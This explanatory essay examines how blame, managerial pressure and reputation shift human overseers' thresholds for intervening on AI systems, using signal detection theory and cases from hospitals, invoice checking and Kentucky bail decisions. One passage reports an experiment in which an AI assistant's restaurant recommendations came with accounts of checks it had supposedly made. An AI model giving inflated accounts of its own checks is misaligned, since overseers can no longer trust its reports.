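# How organizational incentives shift when human overseers intervene on AI systems

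## What an overseer decides, and who bears the cost

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers, welfare agencies and air traffic services all rely on it, usually to catch errors that the system's designers could not remove. The overseer seldom has proof of a fault, and more often has to decide whether a doubt is strong enough to act on. Acting takes time, may annoy colleagues and may turn out to be unnecessary. Organizations therefore influence the decision, whether or not they mean to, through what they reward, question and punish.

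Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, faced such a choice when a computer alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukemia into account. By her account, hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol anyway unless a physician approved an override, and she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative. The Wall Street Journal reported the case in June 2023, and Becker's Hospital Review summarized it, with the hospital's reply, in *Nurses vs. AI*. UC Davis said that it recommends but does not require the protocol, that a nurse with strong doubts should use clinical judgment and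 contact the physician, and that overriding an algorithm brings no discipline "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care."

Both accounts may be honest. If a nurse may object only after calling a doctor, and must answer for it afterwards, an administrator can see the rule as leaving her discretion while she sees it as a prohibition. Beebe was sure the system was wrong, but most people who check an AI system's work are less certain, which makes calling a doctor harder to justify.

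### Watching and stepping in

An overseer is a person whom an organization assigns to watch an AI system's outputs or actions and who has the power to intervene. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) similarly define oversight as supervision of a system by at least one person who typically has authority to influence its operations or effects. They write "oversight person" because "overseer" has negative connotations in the United States. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) hold that oversight must be explicitly assigned, but they treat it as a role rather than a separate job, so a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool can also oversee it.

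Their framework divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. A radiologist monitors by comparing the scan with the tool's markings, and intervenes by changing the report. Monitoring fails if the relevant information never reaches the overseer, or if the overseer misses or misreads it. Intervention fails if the overseer cannot or will not act, or if no available action suits the situation.

How much an overseer has to do also depends on their role in the process. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, describes the usual distinction between a person "in the loop", who takes part in every decision the system makes, and a person "on the loop", who monitors its overall operation. The distinction affects incentives because requiring approval for each output ties every approval to a named person, though a hurried reviewer can still just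 click through. If the system keeps running unless someone intervenes, an overseer can let a fault pass by doing nothing, and there may be no record of who was watching.

An intervention is any act that stops, changes or delays what the system would have done. It comes in three main forms.

- An override changes or disregards a single output, as when the radiologist rewrites one report.
- A halt stops the system, or some part of its work. In the radiology example that Gaube and colleagues work through, a clinical lead suspends the tool for the conditions it has been misreading.
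- An escalation hands the question to someone else, such as a supervisor, a specialist or a second reviewer.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats overriding a decision, pausing the system and escalating a disagreement as separate powers that need separate arrangements. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether operators' task descriptions explicitly mention overriding, whether operators can pause the whole system without risk of reprisal, and whether a formal route exists for settling disagreements, up to senior management if necessary. An override usually affects one case, but a halt delays everyone who depends on the system, so the person who calls it needs a better reason, or at least feels that they do. Escalation takes up a superior's time and shows the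 superior that the overseer was unsure, even though it looks like the mild option.

Real interventions mix these forms. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was treating a newly arrived patient whom the hospital's system had flagged for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that her body might not cope with so much fluid, some of which could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, a physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that would raise her blood pressure without adding fluid. According to IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the physician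 ordered a slow infusion. In both accounts, Hart's escalation to his supervisor failed, and the plan changed only when a doctor who happened to be nearby stepped in.

### Four ways it can turn out

An overseer, such as a clerk who reviews invoices that an AI system has cleared for payment, either intervenes or does not. The system's output is either faulty or sound, so there are four possible outcomes.

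| Outcome | The output | The overseer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Faulty | Intervenes | The clerk holds an invoice that the supplier has sent twice, and the company pays once. |
| Miss | Faulty | Lets it through | The duplicate goes out, and the company pays twice. |
| False alarm | Sound | Intervenes | The clerk holds a genuine repeat order that looks like a duplicate, and the supplier waits a week for the money. |
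| Correct non-intervention | Sound | Lets it through | The genuine invoice goes out on time. |

Judging the clerk by the duplicates alone would be a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people who work with AI, explains why. In the paper's version of the task, a candidate checks a text that contains both unsupported statements and true ones. Correcting an unsupported statement is a hit, and changing a true one is a false alarm. A test that counts only hits rewards suspicion, since a candidate who changes every statement will catch every error.

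The same paper extends the idea to workplace rules. It counts a worker's decision to hold or cancel something that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and recommends raising the matter with whoever has the right to decide. So a doubt too weak to justify an override may still justify an escalation. If the output proves sound, the escalation was also a false alarm, but usually a less harmful one.

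Nurses call an alert a "false alarm" when the machine is wrong, but in this scheme an overseer's false alarm is an intervention against an output that was right. When Beebe followed an alert she believed was wrong and the test came back negative, her outcome as overseer was a miss.

Even that label assumes a standard for what counts as a fault. A hospital might reply that the alert was only a prompt to test, and that testing is sensible even if most flagged patients don't have sepsis. By that standard, the alert could have been sound even though the patient did not have the disease. Organizations that want to count misses and false alarms have to settle the standard first, preferably before a dispute arises about a particular nurse.

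### Seeing the fault, having the power, being willing

Sterz and colleagues start from the claim that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they identify four conditions a person would need to meet to do that.

The first condition is causal power, which means the person must be able to make a relevant difference. For a factory robot, that may require a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. A broken stop button provides only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. The second condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognize the risk and to know which action would reduce it. The third is self-control, which means the person can choose any of the available courses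 of action and follow through. Exhaustion may prevent this, as may a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it. The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the person wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the other interests at stake.

On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and someone who also meets the fourth is effective. All of this comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

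The list reduces to three requirements here: an overseer must be able to see the fault, have the power to act on it, and be willing to act. Epistemic access covers the first, along with the part of self-control that concerns attention, and causal power is the second. This section is about the third, willingness, which is somewhat broader than fitting intentions. A person may sincerely want to prevent harm and still hold back because the consequences of stepping in would be too serious. Beebe told the Journal that she felt "moral distress" at knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it, which suggests that she had good intentions.

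Whether she lacked the power to override or the willingness depends on whose description of the rules is right. If nurses could not depart from the protocol on their own judgment, she could only escalate. If the hospital's version is correct, she had an option to override that Sterz and colleagues would class as unattractive but real, and the consequences of using it deterred her. The visible outcome is the same in both cases, because the blood goes to the laboratory either way.

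The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training and clearer displays may help someone who cannot see the fault, and a working button or written authority helps someone who cannot act. Neither does much for a person who sees the problem, has the button and expects trouble for pressing it. Laux draws a similar distinction between overseers who lack competence and those with the wrong incentives. Gaube and colleagues count willingness among the conditions for intervening, but they also list the perceived downsides of errors and interventions among the things that affect how people interpret evidence. An incentive might therefore cause a failure to see the fault, if someone who expects trouble for speaking up comes to find the evidence less convincing.

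### Two sets of costs

Organizational costs are the harms that misses and false alarms cause the organization and the people it serves. In Beebe's case, the miss led to a needless blood draw, with its expense and infection risk. If the patient had really been septic, a false alarm could have delayed treatment for a deadly condition. A hospital could reasonably want its nurses to accept many unnecessary tests to avoid one such delay.

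Private costs are what the overseer bears for the same errors, in blame, standing, pay or effort. They need not be proportional to the company's losses. If the clerk lets a duplicate invoice through, the company loses the full sum, but an auditor may find the error only a year later, with no record of who approved it. If the clerk holds a genuine invoice, the company loses very little, but the supplier calls the clerk's manager that afternoon. Even a diligent, honest clerk who gives any weight to that call will let through more duplicates than the company would like.

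EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences for themselves, particularly if the system later proves to have been right. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to file a report after each override may also deter overseers who think they could not explain their reasons well. They do not test this, but it is plausible because much expert doubt is hard to put into words.

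Effort differs from the other items on the list because the overseer spends it whether an intervention catches a real error or is a false alarm. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who receives an AI system's recommendation and either accepts it or works the problem out alone, which takes time and thought. In the model, a rational person who faces no threats may still accept the recommendation even when their own answer would be more likely to be right, because the improvement is too small to justify the work.

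Some of the personal consequences for an overseer come from other people's opinions. Overseers are under reputational pressure when their decisions are affected by what others will conclude about their competence or judgment. When UC Davis introduced a chest-worn sensor that tracked patients' vital signs, Beebe and other nurses asked how it would work on different body types and how quickly they had to answer its alerts. Beebe told Scientific American that she felt people then saw them as resistant to technology. A nurse seen that way has a reason to hesitate before disputing the next alert, even if she has good grounds.

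Managerial pressure comes from the targets, workload, approval rules and discipline that an employer sets. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisors had formal authority to override it. EDPS reports that local managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. These managers were under pressure themselves and passed it on to the advisors. Prohibiting overrides took away the advisors' power to act, while discouraging them made advisors less willing to use it. Advisors also had heavy workloads, too little training and unclear guidance, so unwillingness was not the only obstacle.

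Managerial and private pressures often occur together. A rule that a nurse must get a doctor's approval is managerial, but calling a doctor about a doubt that may prove unfounded also exposes her judgment to scrutiny. Private motives can also favor intervention. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override outputs to feel needed, which would produce false alarms instead of misses.

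An overseer's intervention threshold is the strength of evidence of a fault at which they intervene. It can lie anywhere between faint suspicion and near certainty, and a higher threshold means fewer interventions. Two overseers who are equally good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones can have very different thresholds. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the oversight of AI. The theory provides a way to measure an overseer's threshold separately from their ability to detect faults.

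## The intervention threshold in signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how a person or machine decides whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. Researchers developed it in the 1940s, and David Green and John Swets set it out for psychologists in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Langer and colleagues apply it to AI oversight, distinguishing an overseer's sensitivity from response bias, the tendency to report an error given how strong the evidence seems. An overseer with a strong tendency to report has a low intervention threshold.

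Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues had already applied signal detection theory to a related case, a person working with an automatic classifier such as an alarm. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) treat the person and the alarm as two detectors of the same event. The person then makes the final decision, using both the alarm's output and their own observations.

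### Evidence as a number

The clerk in the earlier example checks invoices that an AI system has cleared for payment. Each invoice looks more or less suspicious to the clerk, and signal detection theory represents that impression as a single number, x. An amount that matches last week's payment raises x, and a fresh purchase order lowers it. The clerk doesn't have to think in numbers, as long as some invoices look more suspicious than others.

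Sound invoices vary in how suspicious they look. A genuine repeat order, for example, can look like a duplicate. Plotted by how suspicious they look, sound invoices form a bell curve. By convention, the average of this curve is 0 and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the unit. Faulty invoices form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The distance between the two peaks is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the overseer's sensitivity. This version of the theory is called the equal-variance Gaussian model because both curves are normal, or Gaussian, and equally wide.

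At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide, and the clerk can do no better than chance at telling faulty invoices from sound ones. At a d′ of 2, the typical faulty invoice looks more suspicious than about 98% of sound ones. The curves still overlap, so roughly one in six faulty invoices falls below the midpoint between the peaks, and the same share of sound invoices falls above it.

The clerk therefore needs an intervention threshold, a value of x above which to hold the invoice. The share of faulty invoices above the threshold is the hit rate, H, and the share of sound invoices above it is the false alarm rate, F. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so only a larger d′ lets the clerk catch more faulty invoices without also holding more sound ones.

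### What the best cut-off depends on

The likelihood ratio at any value of x is the height of the faulty curve divided by the height of the sound curve. With a d′ of 2, the ratio at x = 1.5 is about 2.7, which means that a faulty invoice is 2.7 times as likely as a sound one to look exactly that suspicious. The ratio rises steadily with x, so a cut-off on x is equivalent to a cut-off on the ratio. The likelihood ratio at the cut-off is called β (beta).

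The best β depends on how common faults are and on what each of the four outcomes is worth:

β = [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [(value of correct non-intervention + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

P(sound) and P(faulty) are the proportions of sound and faulty outputs, and the costs are positive numbers. The formula gives the point where holding an invoice and paying it have the same expected value. If faults become rarer, β rises because more of the suspicious-looking invoices are sound. It also rises if false alarms cost more and falls if misses cost more.

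In a laboratory experiment reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had students play quality inspectors in a factory where 40% of the items were defective. Students gained 1 point for each correct decision, lost 1 for rejecting an intact item and lost 2 for accepting a defective one. The best β was therefore (0.6/0.4) × (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 1. Defects were less common than intact items, but the penalty for missing one was larger, and the two effects canceled out.

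A second formula converts β into a position on the evidence scale:

x = ln β / d′ + d′/2

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Because ln β is 0 when β is 1, the students' best cut-off without any aid was halfway between the peaks. A β above 1 moves the cut-off to the right of halfway, so the overseer intervenes less often. Only this second formula includes sensitivity, so an employer can change β by changing the consequences of errors for the overseer, even if the overseer's sensitivity stays the same.

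### Two clerks and two managers

The first simplifying assumption that Meyer and Kuchar list is that the operator's payoffs are the same as the system's. A hypothetical example shows what can happen when they differ. Two clerks, Ines and Paul, work in separate offices of the same company. Each checks a batch of 1,000 invoices, 50 of them faulty, and each has a d′ of 2. Correct decisions count as 0. Paying a faulty invoice costs the company 40, and holding a sound one costs it 2.

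Ines's manager judges her by those same costs, so her β is (950/50) × (2/40), or 0.95. Paul's manager forwards him every complaint from a supplier, while duplicates surface only at the yearly audit. For Paul, a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 10, so his β is (950/50) × (10/20), or 9.5.

| | Ines (organizational costs) | Paul (private costs) |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| Cut-off, x | 0.97 | 2.13 |
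| Hit rate, H | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| False alarm rate, F | 0.165 | 0.017 |
| Faulty invoices held | 42.4 | 22.5 |
| Faulty invoices paid | 7.6 | 27.5 |
| Sound invoices held | 156.7 | 15.9 |
| Cost to the company | 618 | 1,132 |

The counts include fractions because they are averages over many such batches. Paul lets through more than three times as many faulty invoices as Ines, and his batch costs the company nearly twice as much as hers. The company is still better off with him than with nobody checking, which would cost it 2,000. Paul's cut-off is also better for him personally, since his errors cost him about 709 and would cost him about 1,719 if he used Ines's cut-off.

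Paul would look better than Ines on most of the figures a company is likely to collect. He makes the right decision on 96% of invoices, against 84% for Ines, and about 59% of the invoices he holds turn out to be faulty, against 21% of hers. A manager who looked only at these numbers might ask Ines to be more like Paul. But accuracy is a poor guide here, because so few invoices are faulty that a clerk who approved everything would be right 95% of the time.

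Suppose both clerks see the same invoice, with x = 1.5. The evidence favors a fault by 2.7 to 1, but sound invoices outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so the chance that this one is faulty is only about one in eight. On average, paying it would cost the company 5 and holding it would cost 1.75, so Ines holds it. For Paul, paying costs 2.5 on average and holding costs 8.75, so he pays it, though he may well have noticed everything she noticed. Ines intervenes when the chance of a fault exceeds about 5%, while Paul waits until it exceeds a third.

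If this account is right, the two clerks' results should switch if they swap managers. Paul's hit rate would rise to 85% and his false alarm rate to 16.5%, while Ines's rates would fall to Paul's old ones, and each would keep a d′ of 2. If Paul still missed half of the duplicates under Ines's manager and held no more sound invoices than before, his cut-off would not have moved, and something other than his old manager was probably keeping it high. If he held many more sound invoices and still missed half of the duplicates, he would have become worse at telling duplicates from sound invoices.

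The company might prefer to train Paul and leave the managers alone. At his β of 9.5, his d′ would have to rise from 2 to about 2.7 to bring the cost back down to the level Ines keeps it at, which is a large gain to expect from a course. Meyer and Kuchar cite a rule that the best joint d′ for two detectors is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. By that rule, adding a second clerk as good as Paul, who worked independently and pooled every observation with him, would give the pair a d′ of about 2.8.

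Real overseers do have such private concerns. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, give the example of bank employees who decide whether a transaction flagged by software is fraudulent. They also weigh their supervisor's trust, their professional status and their reputation.

### Measuring the threshold

Nobody can read x off a clerk's mind, but the hit and false alarm rates are enough to estimate both sensitivity and threshold:

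d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two peaks to the cut-off. An overseer with a positive c leans toward letting outputs through, and one with a negative c leans toward intervening. In this model ln β equals c times d′, so c and β describe the same cut-off on different scales. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for several kinds of task.

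For Ines, z(H) is 1.03 and z(F) is −0.97, so d′ is 2.0 and c is −0.03. For Paul, z(H) is −0.13 and z(F) is −2.13, so d′ is also 2.0, but c is 1.13. These results match the example's assumption that the clerks differ only in their cut-offs.

Small tests need an adjustment because if a clerk catches all ten faults in a trial, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding one half to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. False alarms need the same adjustment. The estimate is still rough with so few cases, so it is better to combine several trials.

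In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to overseers that were themselves AI systems. Five language models judged whether an assistant had recommended a restaurant that met all of a user's criteria. Half of the recommendations were right, and half broke one criterion, which a visible customer review always revealed. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks that the assistant had supposedly made. When the reviews were not labeled by restaurant, a detailed account raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%, which lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%. The overseers still caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, and d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. The shift in c from −0.94 to −1.59 shows that they had become more suspicious.

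Those d′ values call for some caution because, with hit rates so close to 100%, they depend heavily on the adjustment for extreme rates. The rise in false alarms does not depend on that adjustment. The effect also varied by model. Two of Anthropic's Claude models barely changed, while the share of good recommendations that one of Alibaba's Qwen models wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96% when the account also included an explicit claim to have double-checked the key criterion.

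Whether such a shift is a problem depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Chen and colleagues calculate that, for 1,000 recommendations split evenly between right and wrong, the detailed account raises the total harm from 202 to 300 if each error of either kind counts as 1. The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a miss is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

People's thresholds can also move separately from their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered c by between 0.19 and 0.34 compared with working alone, with no significant effect on d′ or overall accuracy. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference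 to c. A hit meant finding a theme, so the result concerns how much evidence people wanted before saying yes, not how ready they were to overrule the AI. Neither experiment involved a manager or a reputation, so together they support only the more basic claim that a threshold can shift while sensitivity stays about the same.

### Why an overseer might catch fewer faults

A clerk whose hit rate falls from 85% to 45% may have adopted a higher cut-off, but the company may assume that the clerk has stopped paying attention. The company can first check the false alarm rate. A higher cut-off reduces interventions of every kind, so false alarms should fall too, as they do for Paul. If Ines instead grows tired, and her hit rate drops to 45% while her false alarm rate stays at 16.5%, her d′ falls from 2 to about 0.85.

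In that case, her c would rise from about 0 to 0.55 even though she had not moved her cut-off. This is because c is measured from the halfway point between the peaks, which shifts when the curves move closer together. Anyone comparing two periods should therefore check d′ before interpreting c.

Both rates can also fall because the overseer has become worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones, so a fall in both does not prove that the overseer is under pressure. If Paul's d′ dropped from 2 to 1 and his costs stayed the same, his best cut-off would move from 2.13 to 2.75, because with weaker evidence an invoice has to look more suspicious before holding it justifies a telephone call from the supplier. He would then hold only 4% of the faulty invoices and 0.3% of the sound ones. The company could detect the drop in d′ by estimating it, if it had enough cases.

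Beliefs about the fault rate are a bigger problem, because they enter the formula for β alongside the costs. Suppose that Paul cared only about the company's losses, but believed that one invoice in 191 was faulty when the true figure was one in 20. His β would be 190 × (2/40), or 9.5 again. His hits, false alarms, d′ and c would all match those of the Paul who fears complaints, so no amount of data on their decisions could distinguish the two cases.

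Someone would have to change one of the causes and see what happened. If Paul is mistaken about the fault rate, showing him the true figure should lower his cut-off. If he is worried about complaints, the figure should make little difference, and having someone else handle the complaints should do more.

An alert from another system also shifts the cut-off by changing the overseer's belief about how likely a fault is. In an example from Meyer and Kuchar, faults and non-faults are equally common, a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and the person and the alarm each have a d′ of 1. The person's best cut-off without the alarm, measured from the halfway point, is −0.69. It drops to −1.32 when the alarm sounds, because a fault is then more likely, and rises to 0.31 when the alarm does not sound. An overseer is therefore right to require stronger evidence before intervening when a good monitoring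 tool shows nothing wrong.

So a high threshold is not always a sign of bad incentives. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who can accept or reject an AI system's advice. If the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting its advice freely can improve the results even when the person is poor at telling good advice from bad, because the occasional errors they let through do less harm than rejecting good advice would. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious. In the invoice example, a miss costs the company twenty times as much as a false alarm, so Ines should hold many invoices that turn out to be sound.

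### Where the model is too simple

The two bell curves may not be equally wide. An invoice can be faulty in many ways, from an exact duplicate to a subtle overcharge, so faulty invoices probably vary more than sound ones in how suspicious they look. Suppose their curve is one and a half times as wide, with its peak still at 2. The same clerk would then appear to have a d′ of 1.66 with Ines's cut-off and 2.04 with Paul's. The company would wrongly conclude that the more reluctant clerk was better at telling faulty invoices from sound ones, when only the cut-off had changed.

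One remedy is to ask overseers to rate their suspicion on a scale, not just to say whether they would intervene. Each point on the scale then serves as a separate cut-off, and the resulting hit and false alarm rates show how wide the curves are. The argument about incentives does not depend on these widths, because the formula for the best β holds whatever shape the curves have. A change in private costs therefore still changes the strength of evidence an overseer wants.

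A more serious omission is time, since the clerk in the example looks at each invoice once and decides. In the account by Gaube and colleagues, overseers notice and interpret cues until they have enough evidence to warrant stepping in. Someone watching a patient or a robot can always wait for one more reading, so a higher threshold means intervening later as well as less often. It may also improve their apparent sensitivity, because they have gathered more evidence by the time they act, but the harm may already have happened. Meyer and Kuchar assume that events are independent over time. Douer and Meyer (2018) acknowledge in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that their related model, which measures how much a person contributes to a joint decision with a machine, also ignores temporal aspects.

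The simple model still works well where there is a natural deadline, such as the day a payment goes out. Elsewhere it can describe the position at a chosen moment, such as ten minutes after the first warning sign, but a full description would also need to include how long the overseer waited.

People also move their cut-offs less than the formula requires. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", and Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from factory inspection, the reading of dental X-rays and military target detection. The students in Douer and Meyer's simulated factory, who had a classifier to help them, did the same. Those with poor eyesight (a d′ of 1) and a good classifier (a d′ of 2.3) should have set their cut-offs for its red and green signals 3.9 apart, but the average gap was 2.0. Their sensitivity with the classifier's help was 2.0, lower than the classifier's alone, so they would have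 done better to ignore what they saw and follow the classifier.

In a second experiment, Douer and Meyer gave people with the same poor eyesight a classifier designed for different incentives from their own. It flagged 99.6% of the defective items, but also 65% of the intact ones. When it showed a green light, the item was 99% likely to be intact, so people should almost never have rejected it. The best cut-off was 4.6, but they used 0.6. When it showed a red light, their cut-off was close to optimal. They seem to have treated the green light as much weaker evidence than it was.

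In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found a similar reluctance in an online fact-checking experiment. People responded too little to the AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information.

If overseers respond to private costs as weakly as they respond to a classifier, the example of Paul exaggerates the damage. If he moved only halfway from Ines's cut-off to his own best one, the company's cost would be about 768. His incentives would still add about 150 to the cost, compared with 513 if he moved all the way. People may respond more strongly to an angry manager than to points in a laboratory, but these experiments had no managers, so they cannot test this. A weak response can also hurt the organization, because overseers used to a high threshold may lower it only part of the way after the company corrects its incentives.

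The most awkward problem in practice is that using the formulas requires knowing which outputs were faulty. A company usually finds out whether the invoices Paul holds were faulty, because someone investigates them. It seldom rechecks the ones he pays, which include his misses, so it cannot calculate his hit rate, d′ or c. It is left with the proportion of his holds that proved justified, and on that measure he looks better than Ines.

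An independent check of a random sample of paid invoices would help, but the sample has to be large. Only about 3% of the invoices Paul pays are faulty, and about 1% of those Ines pays. If the company checked 100 from each clerk, it would expect to find roughly three faults from Paul and one from Ines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company could instead plant known errors, called seeded faults, among the real invoices and count how many each clerk catches. That gives a hit rate much faster, but the planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

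Even a careful check can't always settle whether an output is faulty. Langer and colleagues point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before an output can be judged unfair. Two reviewers may reject different job applicants' scores because they hold different standards, and an analyst who applies a third will count some of their decisions as misses and others as false alarms. The analyst can repeat the calculation under each standard. If an overseer's threshold appears to rise after a change of manager under every standard, the choice of standard is unlikely to explain the rise.

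## How blame and public correction change the cost of intervening

Paul, the reluctant clerk in the invoice example, might have become even more reluctant under a manager who tried hard to be fair. Some errors are easier to see than others, and people can blame an overseer only for the errors they see.

The argument that this raises the intervention threshold has three premises.

1. A successful intervention prevents the harm that would have proved it right. If an overseer halts a robot that was about to hit someone, nobody gets hurt, and colleagues see only a stopped robot.
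2. The cost of stopping is immediate and has a named author. The line stands idle from the moment the overseer presses the button, and everyone knows who pressed it.
3. The cost of letting a fault pass often comes later, and the overseer shares the blame with the system. By then the overseer can say that the software made the error and that other people missed it too.

If all three hold, a false alarm harms the overseer more, relative to a miss, than it harms the organization. β then rises, so the overseer waits for stronger evidence before intervening. Employers' targets and the wish to look skilled also change the threshold, but the argument doesn't depend on either.

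The effect could be large. Suppose a third clerk, Nora, has the same d′ of 2 as Ines and Paul and checks the same mix of invoices, 5% of them faulty. Her manager wants to blame her in proportion to the company's losses, which are 40 for paying a faulty invoice and 2 for holding a sound one. The manager hears about every sound invoice she holds, because the supplier calls, but traces only one in ten of the faulty invoices she pays and puts half the blame for those on the software. A miss therefore brings Nora an average of 40 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2 units of blame, the same as a false alarm. Her β is 19, compared with 0.95 for Ines, and she catches 32% of the faulty invoices, compared with 85% for Ines.

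Nora is at least vindicated when she is right, because the supplier soon confirms that the invoice was a duplicate. If nobody ever found out that she was right, and the supplier complained every time, she would lose 2 by holding an invoice, whether or not it was faulty. She would lose at most 2 by paying it, even if she were certain it was faulty. She would then have no selfish reason to hold any invoice, and the company would depend entirely on her conscience.

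### Jobs where the premises fail

Intervening to prevent harm can remove the evidence of whether the intervention was needed. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released, so the judge gets neither credit for preventing a crime nor blame for jailing someone harmless. This lack of proof does not by itself make people reluctant to intervene. Their reluctance depends largely on what others assume when they cannot tell. Managers may assume that stopping a production line was unnecessary if nobody was hurt, while voters may assume that a judge was right to jail a suspect if no new crime follows.

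Stopping can also carry little risk for the overseer. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a lawsuit. A manager who turns down a good applicant may never learn of the mistake, because the applicant goes to work somewhere else. Rejecting software's recommendation to hire someone is therefore fairly safe for the manager, whereas accepting a bad recommendation means seeing the bad hire at work every day.

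When a released defendant commits a crime, reporters can find out which judge signed the release. If judges try to avoid visible errors they could be blamed for, we would expect them to have a low threshold for keeping people in jail. We would also expect them to release more people if someone else took part of the blame.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky law to test something close to that prediction. After an arrest there, a court officer phones a judge, describes the case, and gets a decision within minutes. The judge can require the defendant to post money before leaving jail or choose what Albright calls lenient bail, which requires none.

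Before June 2011, an algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested using a 24-point checklist, and officers could tell judges whether the total was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). A new law that month added a recommendation of lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the scoring stayed the same. Judges could still demand money if they gave a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk". The recommendation covered about 90% of cases, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% before the law.

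Albright sets out two theories of what a recommendation does. If it only informs judges about risk, the law should have changed nothing, because judges already had the risk levels. If it also reduces their liability, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, because a judge whose decision went wrong could now say that the legislature had recommended it.

Albright first uses differences-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over time. High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after the law, so Albright uses them to estimate what would probably have happened without it. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, from a base of 31%, an increase of about half. The two groups had not been diverging before the law, although Albright had less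 than three months of earlier data.

The second design concentrates on defendants near the cut-off, where a score of 13 brought a recommendation and a score of 14 did not. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. This was partly because judges heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and because defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. But those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points. Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14, so this is an increase of roughly 40%.

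The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may have ignored until then, so the recommendation may not account for the whole change. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation at between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% for marginal cases. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%, for people arrested on misdemeanors who had no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed an algorithm to identify them as low risk.

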